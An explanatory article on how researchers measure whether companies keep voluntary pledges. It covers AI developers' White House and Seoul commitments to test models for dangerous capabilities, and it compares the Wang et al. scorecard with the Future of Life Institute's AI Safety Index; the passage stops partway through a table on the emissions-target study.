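# Measuring whether companies keep voluntary pledges, including AI developers' pledges to test for dangerous capabilities

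## What it means to keep a voluntary pledge

A voluntary pledge is a company's public promise to do something the law doesn't require, such as cutting solvent emissions, taking salt out of its soups or no longer lending to coal mines. Governments often broker these pledges, sometimes in place of regulation and sometimes to fill the gap until regulation arrives. Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) developers have signed several. They have promised, among other things, to run capability tests, which evaluate whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

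People who ask whether a company kept its pledge may be asking about follow-through, which is whether the company did what it promised, or about the pledge effect, which is whether it acted differently because it had promised. The answers can differ. For example, someone who promised to give up smoking and did so might have quit without the promise.

| | The promise changed behaviour | The promise changed nothing |
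|---|---|---|
| **Promise kept** | A smoker promises her daughter to quit by New Year and does. Without the promise she would still be smoking. | A man who lost his taste for cigarettes last spring promises not to smoke, and doesn't. |
| **Promise broken** | A smoker promises to quit and, because of the promise, gets from twenty a day down to five. | A smoker promises to quit and still smokes twenty a day. |

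Suppose two people promise not to smoke. One had already stopped, and the other cuts down by three quarters. In a simple count of kept promises, the first is a success and the second is a failure, although only the second person's promise reduced any smoking. An investor deciding whether to believe a company's next announcement mostly cares about follow-through, which is whether the company did what it pledged. A government deciding whether it can do without a law needs to know the pledge effect, which is how much the pledge changed what the company did.

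### What would have happened anyway

An observer with enough access to a company can observe follow-through directly. The pledge effect is the difference between what the company did and the counterfactual, which is what it would have done had it never signed. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, however much access they have, so researchers have to estimate it, and most methods in this field are ways of doing so.

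In *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, the political scientist Kathryn Harrison describes three comparisons, each harder to make than the one before. An evaluator can compare a company's conduct with its conduct in a base year, with an estimate of what it would have done without the pledge ("business as usual"), or with what a different policy would have achieved. Suppose a factory releases 100 tonnes of a solvent in the year it signs a pledge and 70 tonnes five years later. Compared with the base year, releases have fallen by 30 tonnes. If rising solvent prices would have reduced releases to 80 tonnes anyway, the pledge accounts for only 10 tonnes of that cut. If the government would otherwise have passed a rule forcing releases down to 50 tonnes, they are 20 tonnes higher than they would have been under the rule. Harrison observes that advocates of voluntary programmes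 tend to count any improvement on the base year as a success, while critics of regulation judge regulation by whether compliance is complete.

Companies have several reasons to improve without a pledge. Waste costs money, and customers, lenders or insurers may press for cleaner production. A company may also act to prevent a new law, which makes it hard to tell whether the pledge or the threat of regulation caused the improvement. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, roughly two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements.

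Comparing companies that signed with companies that did not has its own problem, selection bias, because companies that sign tend to differ beforehand from those that do not. If the cleanest firms sign, they will look cleaner than the others afterwards even if the pledge did nothing. The bias can also run the other way. Analysts of the energy-saving programmes of the 1970s disagreed about its direction, and one argued that the people who joined had the most left to gain and would have done less than the non-joiners without the programme. Harrison finds this plausible where a programme pays subsidies and turns away anyone who has already made the investment. Where there is no subsidy, people who have already paid for the investment can join and are the most likely to, so a naive comparison overstates the programme's effect. The AI testing pledges offer no subsidy, and a developer that already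 tested its models could sign at almost no cost.

### From promise to benefit

Several steps separate a promise from any good it does. The company makes the promise, publishes a policy, and changes its practice. The changed practice produces a result, and the result benefits somebody. For example, a food company promises to reduce salt, publishes targets for each product, and changes its recipes. Its customers then eat less salt, and some of them avoid a stroke. Similarly, an AI developer promises to test its models and publishes a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Its staff then run the tests before release. The company learns what the model can do, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if necessary. The public benefits if fewer people get help with a weapon.

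Studies can measure at any of these links, but some are easier to measure than others. Anyone can read a published policy. Practice happens on company premises, so outsiders mostly depend on disclosure (what a company publishes about its conduct, not the conduct itself) unless an auditor or an insider lets them see more. Physical results are easier to measure, since a laboratory can test the salt in a soup and a sensor can detect a solvent at the factory fence. People care about social benefit, but it is furthest from the promise and has the most other causes.

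Evaluators therefore tend to measure only the early steps in the chain. A European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, again reported by Harrison, found that 118 did not require firms to report the results of their compliance monitoring, and 47 required no monitoring. The Canadian chemical industry's Responsible Care code provided for independent audits, but the auditors checked only whether a plant had all the parts of an environmental management system, not what it emitted. A plant could pass without any substantive change, meaning a change in what the company does, such as lowering emissions or testing an AI model before release.

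Capability tests are hard to study from outside. Companies run them out of public view, and their immediate result is internal knowledge, which no sensor can detect. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an unreported test was ever run.

### Decoupling

Organisational sociologists call a break in this chain "decoupling". In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) described formal structure as "myth and ceremony". They argued that organisations adopt the policies and offices society expects of them because doing so brings legitimacy and resources. To keep that legitimacy without disrupting the work, organisations let their formal structure and day-to-day activities diverge. The idea grew out of research on schools, where official standards satisfied governments and communities while teaching went on much as before.

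For two decades the evidence came mainly from case studies, since decoupling is hard to observe across many organisations. James Westphal and Edward Zajac addressed this by studying share buyback plans, because each plan specifies an amount. It is a written policy, approved by a company's board, to buy a stated quantity of the company's own shares. Investors usually welcome the announcement, and the share price tends to rise. But the plan sets no date for the purchases, so managers can announce it and then buy few shares or none.

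Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized US firms. These firms adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the preceding five years. For each year, the study divided the shares a firm bought by the shares it could have bought under its plan, and the average was 9%. To account for selection, it first modelled which firms adopted a plan, then used that estimate in analysing how much the adopters bought. Firms bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, for instance because of long tenure or because most of the directors had arrived during that tenure. They also bought less when they shared directors with other firms that had not carried out their own plans, which suggests that executives learn from one another that an announcement is enough.

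The study shows that a gap between policy and practice can be measured and partly predicted. It does not show that firms broke 91% of their promises, because a plan may run for years and a promise without a deadline is very hard to break. The effect of executive power was also small. An increase of about one standard deviation on the index was associated with companies buying 0.4 percentage points fewer of the available shares in a year. The long-term incentive plans that companies adopted from the 1970s, supposedly to tie executives' pay to performance, are a clearer case. Westphal and Zajac report that companies granted no shares at all under 54% of these plans.

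*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found that early adopters of these plans were more likely to be sincere, while later adopters seemed to want legitimacy. If pledges follow the same pattern, the first signatories' record is a poor guide to the behavior of companies that join once signing has become normal. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), which used ten years of data on more than 400 corporations, found that purely symbolic plans could please shareholders and also deter more substantive reforms of corporate governance. A pledge can therefore have a negative effect, because a promise that nobody carries out may still relieve the pressure that would have produced something better.

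A company's practice can depart from its pledge without bad faith. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures differed in how and why their practices departed from their stated policies. When local units responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. The same could plausibly happen in an AI company where one team writes the safety framework and another is trying to meet a release deadline.

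Everything so far concerns a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a different gap, between means and ends, has become more common and does more damage. An organisation with this gap does what its policy requires without achieving the policy's purpose. They expect this where the connection between means and ends is hard to see. Organisations in that position build ever more complicated internal structures, constantly reform themselves, and often divert resources from their core goals into monitoring and evaluation. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling (2024)* concludes that research on corporate social responsibility has to establish how companies' programmes affect the environment and society, as well as whether companies carry them out.

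Capability testing is highly vulnerable to means–ends decoupling. A developer may run every test in its framework on time and still learn little if the testers put too little effort into elicitation, or drawing out the most a model can do. The model scores low, the company releases it, and someone more persistent later gets the dangerous answer. A study that only counted tests would record a success because the developer ran all of them.

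### What AI developers promised

The first of the AI testing pledges dates from July 2023, when seven companies made commitments to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. Under the first, the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out what harm it can do. For all major public releases within the pledge's scope, they were to develop a detailed testing regime that drew on independent experts and gave "significant attention" to the following:

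- biological, chemical and radiological risks, including whether the model makes weapons easier to develop or acquire
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- what the model can do when connected to tools and other systems, up to controlling physical equipment
- whether the model can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The sixth commitment is to publish a report for each significant new release in scope. The report includes the company's safety evaluations, but it includes dangerous-capability results only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

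The red-teaming commitment itself does not say that testing must happen before release. The preamble refers to making products safe before the public gets them, and the White House's fact sheet for the pledge's next round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), promises testing of AI systems "before their release". A company that tested a week after launch would therefore have broken the pledge as the fact sheet summarises it, but arguably not as it was written.

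Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in that next round, in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the reference points. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), published that September, instead covers models more powerful than the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

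The change can determine whether a company has broken its pledge. If a company's best model is well below GPT-4 and it releases a better one that is still below GPT-4, it owes a test under the September wording but not under the July wording. The July wording also leaves unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the time of each release. On the first reading, nearly every large model of later years is in scope. On the second, a company that always trails the leader never has to test anything. Under either text, a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model falls outside the pledge, and neither text gives a measure of "overall more powerful". The September text also softened the list of risks, which now deserve attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The September documents do not move the seven July signatories to the new wording, so a careful study has to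 apply different criteria to different companies.

The pledge came with no enforcement. However, the law firm Proskauer's *Busy Week in AI* (2023) suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might pursue a company that falsely claimed to have complied.

The other main pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories: nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia,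 Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

Unlike the White House pledge, this one set a deadline for each company to publish a safety framework: the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The companies agreed to assess risks "before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training" (text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They were to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, check whether a model had crossed them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model. They also promised public transparency about these steps, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

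Outsiders can check some of these words and not others:

| What the companies promised | Pledge | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety framework by the summit in France | Seoul | Yes. The document was online by then or it was not. |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk, with an explanation and examples | Seoul | Yes, as to whether the framework contains them. Whether they are sensible is a matter of judgement. |
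| A report on each "significant" release in scope | White House | Mostly. The report is public, but the company decides what is significant and in scope. |
| External red-teaming | White House, Seoul | Partly. The outside tester can confirm it, if the contract allows. |
| Risk assessment "before deploying" | Seoul | Partly. The release date is public and the date of the assessment usually is not. |
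| Internal red-teaming | White House, Seoul | No, except through the company's own account. |
| "Significant attention" to biological and cyber risks | White House | No. The pledge sets no amount. |
| External evaluations considered "as appropriate" | Seoul | No. The company judges what is appropriate. |
| Disclosure where "responsible" or not disproportionate | White House, Seoul | No. A reader cannot tell a withheld result from a missing one. |
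| No deployment if risks stay above the threshold | Seoul | Hardly. A shelved model leaves no public trace, and only the company knows how a released one scored. |

The promises that outsiders can check are mostly promises to publish something, and they can't check most of the promises about testing, which are the reason people wanted the pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the signatories on their public documents. It notes that, apart from the reporting commitment, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did. A missing document may therefore mean only that a company did the work without publishing evidence of it.

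On the pledge effect, there is good reason to suspect that companies would have done some of what they promised anyway. Proskauer noted at the time that the White House commitments reflected existing safety practices. The Seoul signatories were to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", and in the UK government announcement an OpenAI executive pointed to the framework the company had adopted the year before. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first such policies to September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Those early publishers had already kept the Seoul promise to have a framework when they signed. Companies that had published nothing by May 2024 are more informative cases, though some of them might have followed the leaders without a summit. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges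 require companies to report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether pledging changed anything. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text required signatories to state what testing they did before they signed, so researchers have to piece that baseline together from older publications.

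## Scorecards built from published documents

The easiest way to check a pledge is to read what its signatories publish. A researcher breaks the pledge into separate promises, looks for a document that shows the company keeping each one, and tallies the results in a scorecard. This takes no inside access and little cooperation, and the researcher can apply the same questions to every signatory. A scorecard measures disclosure, so its value as a measure of follow-through depends on how much of their conduct companies choose to publish.

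### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues built the first comprehensive scorecard for the White House pledge. They divided its eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken word for word from the pledge and turned into a yes-or-no question. The red-teaming commitment became three questions: whether the company's own staff attacked its models, whether outsiders did, and whether the testing covered all the risks listed in the pledge. The public reporting commitment became seven questions. The rest cover topics such as sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, watermarking AI-generated images and sound, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The scorecard gives each of 16 companies a one or a zero on every question, for 480 scores in total.

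A company's overall percentage mostly measures things other than testing. Only three of the 30 questions cover testing, and three more cover whether the company reported on safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial tests.

Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had deliberately published about itself by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts, safety frameworks and model cards (the fact sheets developers release with a model). They left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses, reasoning that this is fairer because each company then controls its own score. They first read each company's main documents, then ran a standard query for each company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and checked the pages it returned. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship as of the cutoff date.

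Two authors independently scored all 480 cells, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each. Most disagreements arose because the pledge was vague and companies documented their work unevenly. For example, the pledge commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams" but doesn't explain what that involves. The researchers decided that a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. They developed criteria like this one as disagreements came up, so the documents being scored partly shaped the rubric.

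The scorers agreed on 75.6% of cells, which the study describes as substantial agreement. But each cell had only two possible scores, so scorers would often agree by chance. If each had awarded points at random in about 53% of cells, the study's final average, they would have matched on about half the cells. Their actual agreement was about halfway between that chance level and perfect agreement. The published justifications for every final score are more reassuring, because readers can check and dispute any score they doubt.

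### The spread, and three different averages

In the conference paper, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score, 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple the lowest, four points (13.3%). Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. No other company scored above 53.3%. The top six were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten.

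Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had at least 15 months, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the pledge better. If so, the gap reflects which companies signed early and doesn't measure the effect of signing.

The best figure for the study's overall average is 53.3%, or 256 points out of 480, from the final scores in the conference paper. Wang and colleagues' abstract on the conference's web page still gives 52%, in line with an earlier set of scores that totaled 251 points, or 52.3%. The total rose by five points because the number of companies credited with sharing information with other companies went from seven to nine, and Palantir received all three points for protecting model weights. The abstract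 in the conference paper gives 54%, which matches neither set of scores and looks like a mistake.

Wang and colleagues gave Palantir its three points for weight security by default, because as far as they knew it does not develop frontier models. Before that change, the 16 companies had earned 8 of the 48 available points, which is the 17% average in the study's abstract. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had two points each, Amazon and Google had one each, and the other 11 companies had none. Palantir's points raise the average to 22.9%, though no company had shown any more security than before. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 of 45, or 18%, so the 17% figure better describes what the companies disclosed.

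Defaults matter even more for watermarking, which had the highest average of any commitment, at 92.2%. Half of the companies make no models that produce sound or images, and each of them got all four points automatically. Together with Palantir's three, that makes 35 points for promises that didn't apply. Without those 35 items, companies showed evidence for 221 of the remaining 445, or just under 50%.

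### The red-teaming scores

On the three red-teaming questions, the companies earned 17 of 48 points, an average of 35%:

| Company | Own staff tested | Outsiders tested | Testing covered every listed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | Yes | No |
| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce | No | No | No |

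The justifications that Wang and colleagues published are more informative than the scores. Google did not get the point for coverage because its report on the Gemini models covered weapons and societal risks but not what a model can do when connected to tools and other systems. Meta showed no evidence of testing for those capabilities or for self-replication. Microsoft reported that it was building up external red-teaming but did not make clear whether anyone outside the company had tested its models.

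The companies in the bottom row all scored zero, but they differed in how much they disclosed. The scorers found nothing for Palantir. Apple described manual and automated red-teaming, with people from inside and outside the company, but not which risks they looked for. Inflection mentioned commissioning outside experts but gave no details. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones, but scored zero because nothing showed that the internal exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, or that the external ones amounted to a detailed testing regime.

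Cohere earned its external point by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, an event at which members of the public attacked several companies' models. The documents give no good reason to think Cohere did more testing than Salesforce, despite its higher score. IBM got no points for red-teaming, but it got the point for reporting on adversarial testing because its technical report gives red-teaming results. These scores are consistent because the red-teaming questions required coverage of particular risks and the reporting question did not. A reader who sees only the first three columns could wrongly conclude that IBM did no red-teaming.

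Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published some safety evaluations but scored zero on the question about reporting them, mainly because the results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A company that ran the biological tests but withheld what it found under the pledge's exception for results too dangerous to publish would get the same score as one that never ran the tests.

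A "yes" is also limited evidence, because it shows that a company publicly described the testing but not how hard the testers tried.

### What a zero means

In this study, a zero means that the search did not find enough public evidence that the company had taken the action being scored. The company may still have taken it, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything.

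Suppose that a company shows evidence for 16 of the 30 indicators and is silent on the other 14. If it did *k* of the silent items without publishing anything, its true rate of follow-through is (16 + *k*) / 30:

| Silent items the company actually did | True follow-through |
|---|---|
| 0 of 14 | 53% |
| 7 of 14 | 77% |
| 14 of 14 | 100% |

The company's score of 53% is the bottom of the range, and is correct only if the company failed on every item it didn't document. The score also relies on the company's own account of the 16 items it did document.

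IBM scored 16 points, but four were given by default for watermarking promises that did not apply to it. It therefore showed evidence for 12 of the 26 promises that did apply, or 46%. Of its 14 zeros, only about five were cases where Wang and colleagues found nothing relevant. In eight others, they found something relevant but judged it too thin. For instance, IBM sells its clients services for protecting sensitive systems but does not clearly disclose that it uses them for its own models. The remaining zero concerned a government-run consortium that IBM had joined, where the scorers saw no sign that members exchange sensitive information about risks. One of the eight thin cases, the missing weapons-risk results, involved a promise to report, so IBM could not have kept it in private. IBM's true figure is therefore somewhere between 46% and 96%.

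Ranges this wide make it hard to rank companies. OpenAI's true figure is above 83%, and IBM's could be higher or lower than that. A reader can conclude from the scores that OpenAI kept more of its promises only by assuming that both companies published roughly the same share of what they did, which is doubtful for such different companies. A developer whose product is a famous chatbot has a strong reason to publish a long safety report with each release, while a firm that sells software to other businesses may answer the same questions privately in a contract.

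Wang and colleagues score silence as zero for two reasons. The commitments were public and prominent, and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency, so it seemed fair to judge them on what they disclosed. They also argue that companies could probably publish more without harming their finances, reputation or security. On weight security, where secrecy is easiest to defend, at least one company had met each of the three indicators, which suggests that others could as well. Incentives are a further reason to score silence as zero, because a company with something to hide would do best by publishing nothing if evaluators treated silence as neutral.

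An obvious objection is that scoring companies on what they publish holds them to a promise they did not make. The objection is strongest for weight security, where a detailed public account of the defences would help an attacker. The paper acknowledges that full transparency could undermine this security, and that companies are sometimes not free to reveal what they have told a government. The 17% average may therefore reflect poor security, sensible discretion, or both, and the scorecard cannot distinguish between them.

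Both sides have a point, and most of their disagreement goes away once the score is labeled by what it measures. Giving a company zero for a pledge it has published nothing about is correct when measuring disclosure, but the resulting score is only a lower bound on follow-through. Researchers could report it as a lower bound, with separate counts of pledges shown to have been kept, pledges with thin evidence and pledges with none.

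The seven public-reporting indicators differ from the others because companies promised to publish, so a missing document does count as a failure to deliver. Companies averaged 64% on these indicators. But Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model, whether or not the pledge covered it. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a fairly small model that was not at the frontier, so under the July wording Microsoft may not have owed a report on it.

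The scorecard can also overstate companies' performance. The scorers gave credit for any constructive step and deducted no points when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the authors note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

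The method also doesn't separate what companies did because of the pledge from what they were already doing. The standard search query covered everything since the beginning of 2023, half a year before any company signed. Two of Meta's points, for a climate research partnership and an AI course, are based on company announcements from 2022. These programmes count as follow-through because Meta did what the pledge describes, but the pledge cannot have caused them because they began before it.

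Eight of the 16 companies published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, but Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. The scorers counted that towards public reporting and gave credit for information sharing only when a company shared something beyond what it had made public. Salesforce pointed to its programme of rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a page that lists each of its commitments alongside what it has done about them. Such a page makes scoring much easier, although it is still the company's own account.

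Other reviews have run into the same problem. In 2025 the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, reviewed the signatories of a 2024 accord against deceptive AI content in elections, and it had to rely mainly on the companies' own accounts. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, found formal safety documents for only 4 of 30 agents. That count of documents is sound, but it doesn't show how many of the other 26 agents someone had tested without writing up the results.

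### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July 2026. The institute's staff gather the evidence, and outside experts use it to assign grades like those on an American school report. The Index covers AI safety practice in general, and the White House and Seoul pledges are only part of the background.

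This edition has 37 indicators in six domains and covers nine companies. The institute chose companies at the frontier of AI and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they used press investigations and outside test results as well as company documents. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protections and the terms on which outside testers work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (which signed the Seoul pledge as Zhipu.ai) answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

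Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain within their expertise, judging against an absolute standard. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. The institute then converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them across reviewers to score each domain. The overall score was the average of the six domain scores.

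| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

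(In one passage of the Index OpenAI has a C+ overall. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the C in the institute's own table is right.)

Risk assessment is the domain closest to the testing pledges. Its six indicators cover capability tests, how openly a company describes its methods for eliciting a model's capabilities, trials with human participants that measure how much a model helps people do harm, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. No company had run such a human trial on the flagship model under review, and almost none had let a truly independent party check its evaluations. The reviewers credited OpenAI for the breadth of its testing, but OpenAI had also disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the model had been in broad use inside the company for some time. One reviewer found "gaping holes"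 at xAI, including a lack of data on whether the model could do AI research. The reviewers had little or nothing to assess for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, and all four got an F.

### A checklist or a panel

The checklist is much easier to repeat than the panel's grading. Someone who distrusts a score in the White House study can read the justification, open the source and score the cell again, and the study reports how often its two scorers differed. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers but keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ means that all the reviewers thought the company middling or that one gave an A and another a D. A second panel might well give different grades based on the same evidence, and nobody has published a test of whether it would.

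The Index's panel can assess companies in more detail than Wang and colleagues' rubric can. The rubric gives a company one point or none for external red-teaming, while the Index's reviewers could ask who paid the testers, how much access they had, whether they were free to publish, and when they finished. The reviewers could also count conduct against a company, as when they noted that four leading developers had weakened earlier pledges to pause. Some of this detail comes from the survey, which lets companies get credit for work they haven't published.

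The survey also complicates the comparison, because answering it is itself one of the 37 indicators. A company that doesn't answer loses credit on that indicator and also gives up the chance to supply evidence. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not, so the order of those two could easily depend on the survey. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it sent no answers. Readers can't tell from the published grades how much of that fall was due to xAI's conduct rather than its failure to answer.

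Elsewhere, the Index has no consistent way of scoring companies' silence. The Future of Life Institute chose indicators on topics where companies disclose enough to be compared, so it has none for the security of model weights, on which Wang and colleagues gave most companies zero. Omitting a topic avoids unfair accusations, but it also means that an industry loses no marks for being secretive. On the topics that were included, reviewers interpreted missing evidence differently. When they assessed how DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai treat whistleblowers, some thought there was little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there had been no reports of retaliation either. A fixed rule that silence scores zero may be harsh, but it applies equally to every company.

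Bias is another problem, because the Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of the Index's indicators is endorsement of the 2025 statement, and another covers a company's stance on AI safety regulation. The institute also chose the panel, which includes the founder of Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. A company that tested its models thoroughly but opposed the institute's politics would lose marks for reasons unrelated to testing.

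Endorsing the statement and answering the survey are two of ten indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, the two would make up a thirtieth of the overall grade, or at most 0.14 points. That could change a company's letter grade (OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points) but could not close the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. Since reviewers chose their own weights, the real figure could be larger or smaller. The risk-assessment grades include neither indicator, so they are better for assessing the testing pledges. They could still be biased in a subtler way, because the institute chooses the reviewers and decides which practices count as good.

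Wang and colleagues had less room for this kind of bias because they took their indicators from the wording of the pledge, which the companies had accepted. Scorers still have to judge what that wording requires, as the Salesforce and Cohere scores show. The Index gives companies credit for signing the Seoul pledge, so its grades are hard to use as evidence of whether signing changes anything.

Four developers appear in both exercises, in nearly the same order. From highest to lowest, Wang and colleagues rank OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, while the Index ranks Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The scores differ much more than the rankings. Anthropic received 80% of the maximum on Wang and colleagues' checklist and 62% on the Index, while Meta received 67% and 31%. Some of the difference must come from the 17 months between the two cutoff dates and from the different subjects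 covered. Some probably comes from the Index grading how well a company did something, when Wang and colleagues checked only whether it had published evidence of doing it at all.

The two exercises are not independent, so their similar rankings only weakly confirm each other. Both rely heavily on the companies' own technical reports and model cards, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The institute also draws on evidence from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety frameworks, and on the research tracker of AI Lab Watch, another scorecard project. If a developer's report described a test that nobody ran, the developer could get credit for it on every one of these scorecards.

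## Following a pledge to its due date

A scorecard records what companies have published on the day the researcher looks. When a pledge has a due date, a researcher can wait until then and check what happened to the pledge. Corporate climate targets suit this method because a typical target includes both a quantity and a year. The main AI testing pledges contain only one fixed date, the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

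### What became of the 2020 emissions targets

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed up corporate emissions targets that ended in 2020. They used data from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which asks companies in a yearly climate survey whether they have an emissions target and, if so, what it covers, when it ends and how much of it they have completed. The researchers kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either a firm's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought. On average, these targets called for a cut of about 24%. The sample had 1,041 firms, whose direct emissions in 2020 were about 5% of the world total.

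Of these firms, 633 (60.8%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (30.7%) had what Jiang and colleagues call "disappeared" targets, meaning that the firm's last report on the target came before the 2021 survey, which covered 2020, and showed it had not yet been met. For example, a company might announce a 2020 target in 2016, report its progress for two years, and leave the target out of its answers from 2019 onwards. The sample excludes firms that stopped answering the survey altogether, so the companies in this group still reported to CDP but no longer mentioned the target.

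Some firms had several targets. A firm that missed any target counted as a failure, but a firm counted as disappeared only if it had no met or missed targets. A firm that met one target and silently dropped another therefore counted as a success, so the share of firms that let at least one target disappear may be higher than 30.7%.

Some of the companies whose targets disappeared seem to have quietly removed a target they were likely to miss, while others replaced theirs with a tougher one that had a later end date. This fits the data, because as a group these companies cut their emissions about as much as companies that met their targets, but were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

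Jiang and colleagues could check the outcome for some of the firms that had stopped mentioning their targets. These firms had absolute targets, which set a total amount of emissions, and still reported their totals. The researchers compared each firm's 2020 emissions with its target and found that 63.2% of these firms would have missed their targets. They couldn't check intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of output or sales, because they didn't have the 2020 output or sales figures that each firm would have used.

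The success rate depends heavily on how the researcher treats the 320 disappeared firms:

| Treatment of the 320 disappeared firms | Successes | Firms counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them all as misses | 633 | 1,041 | 61% |
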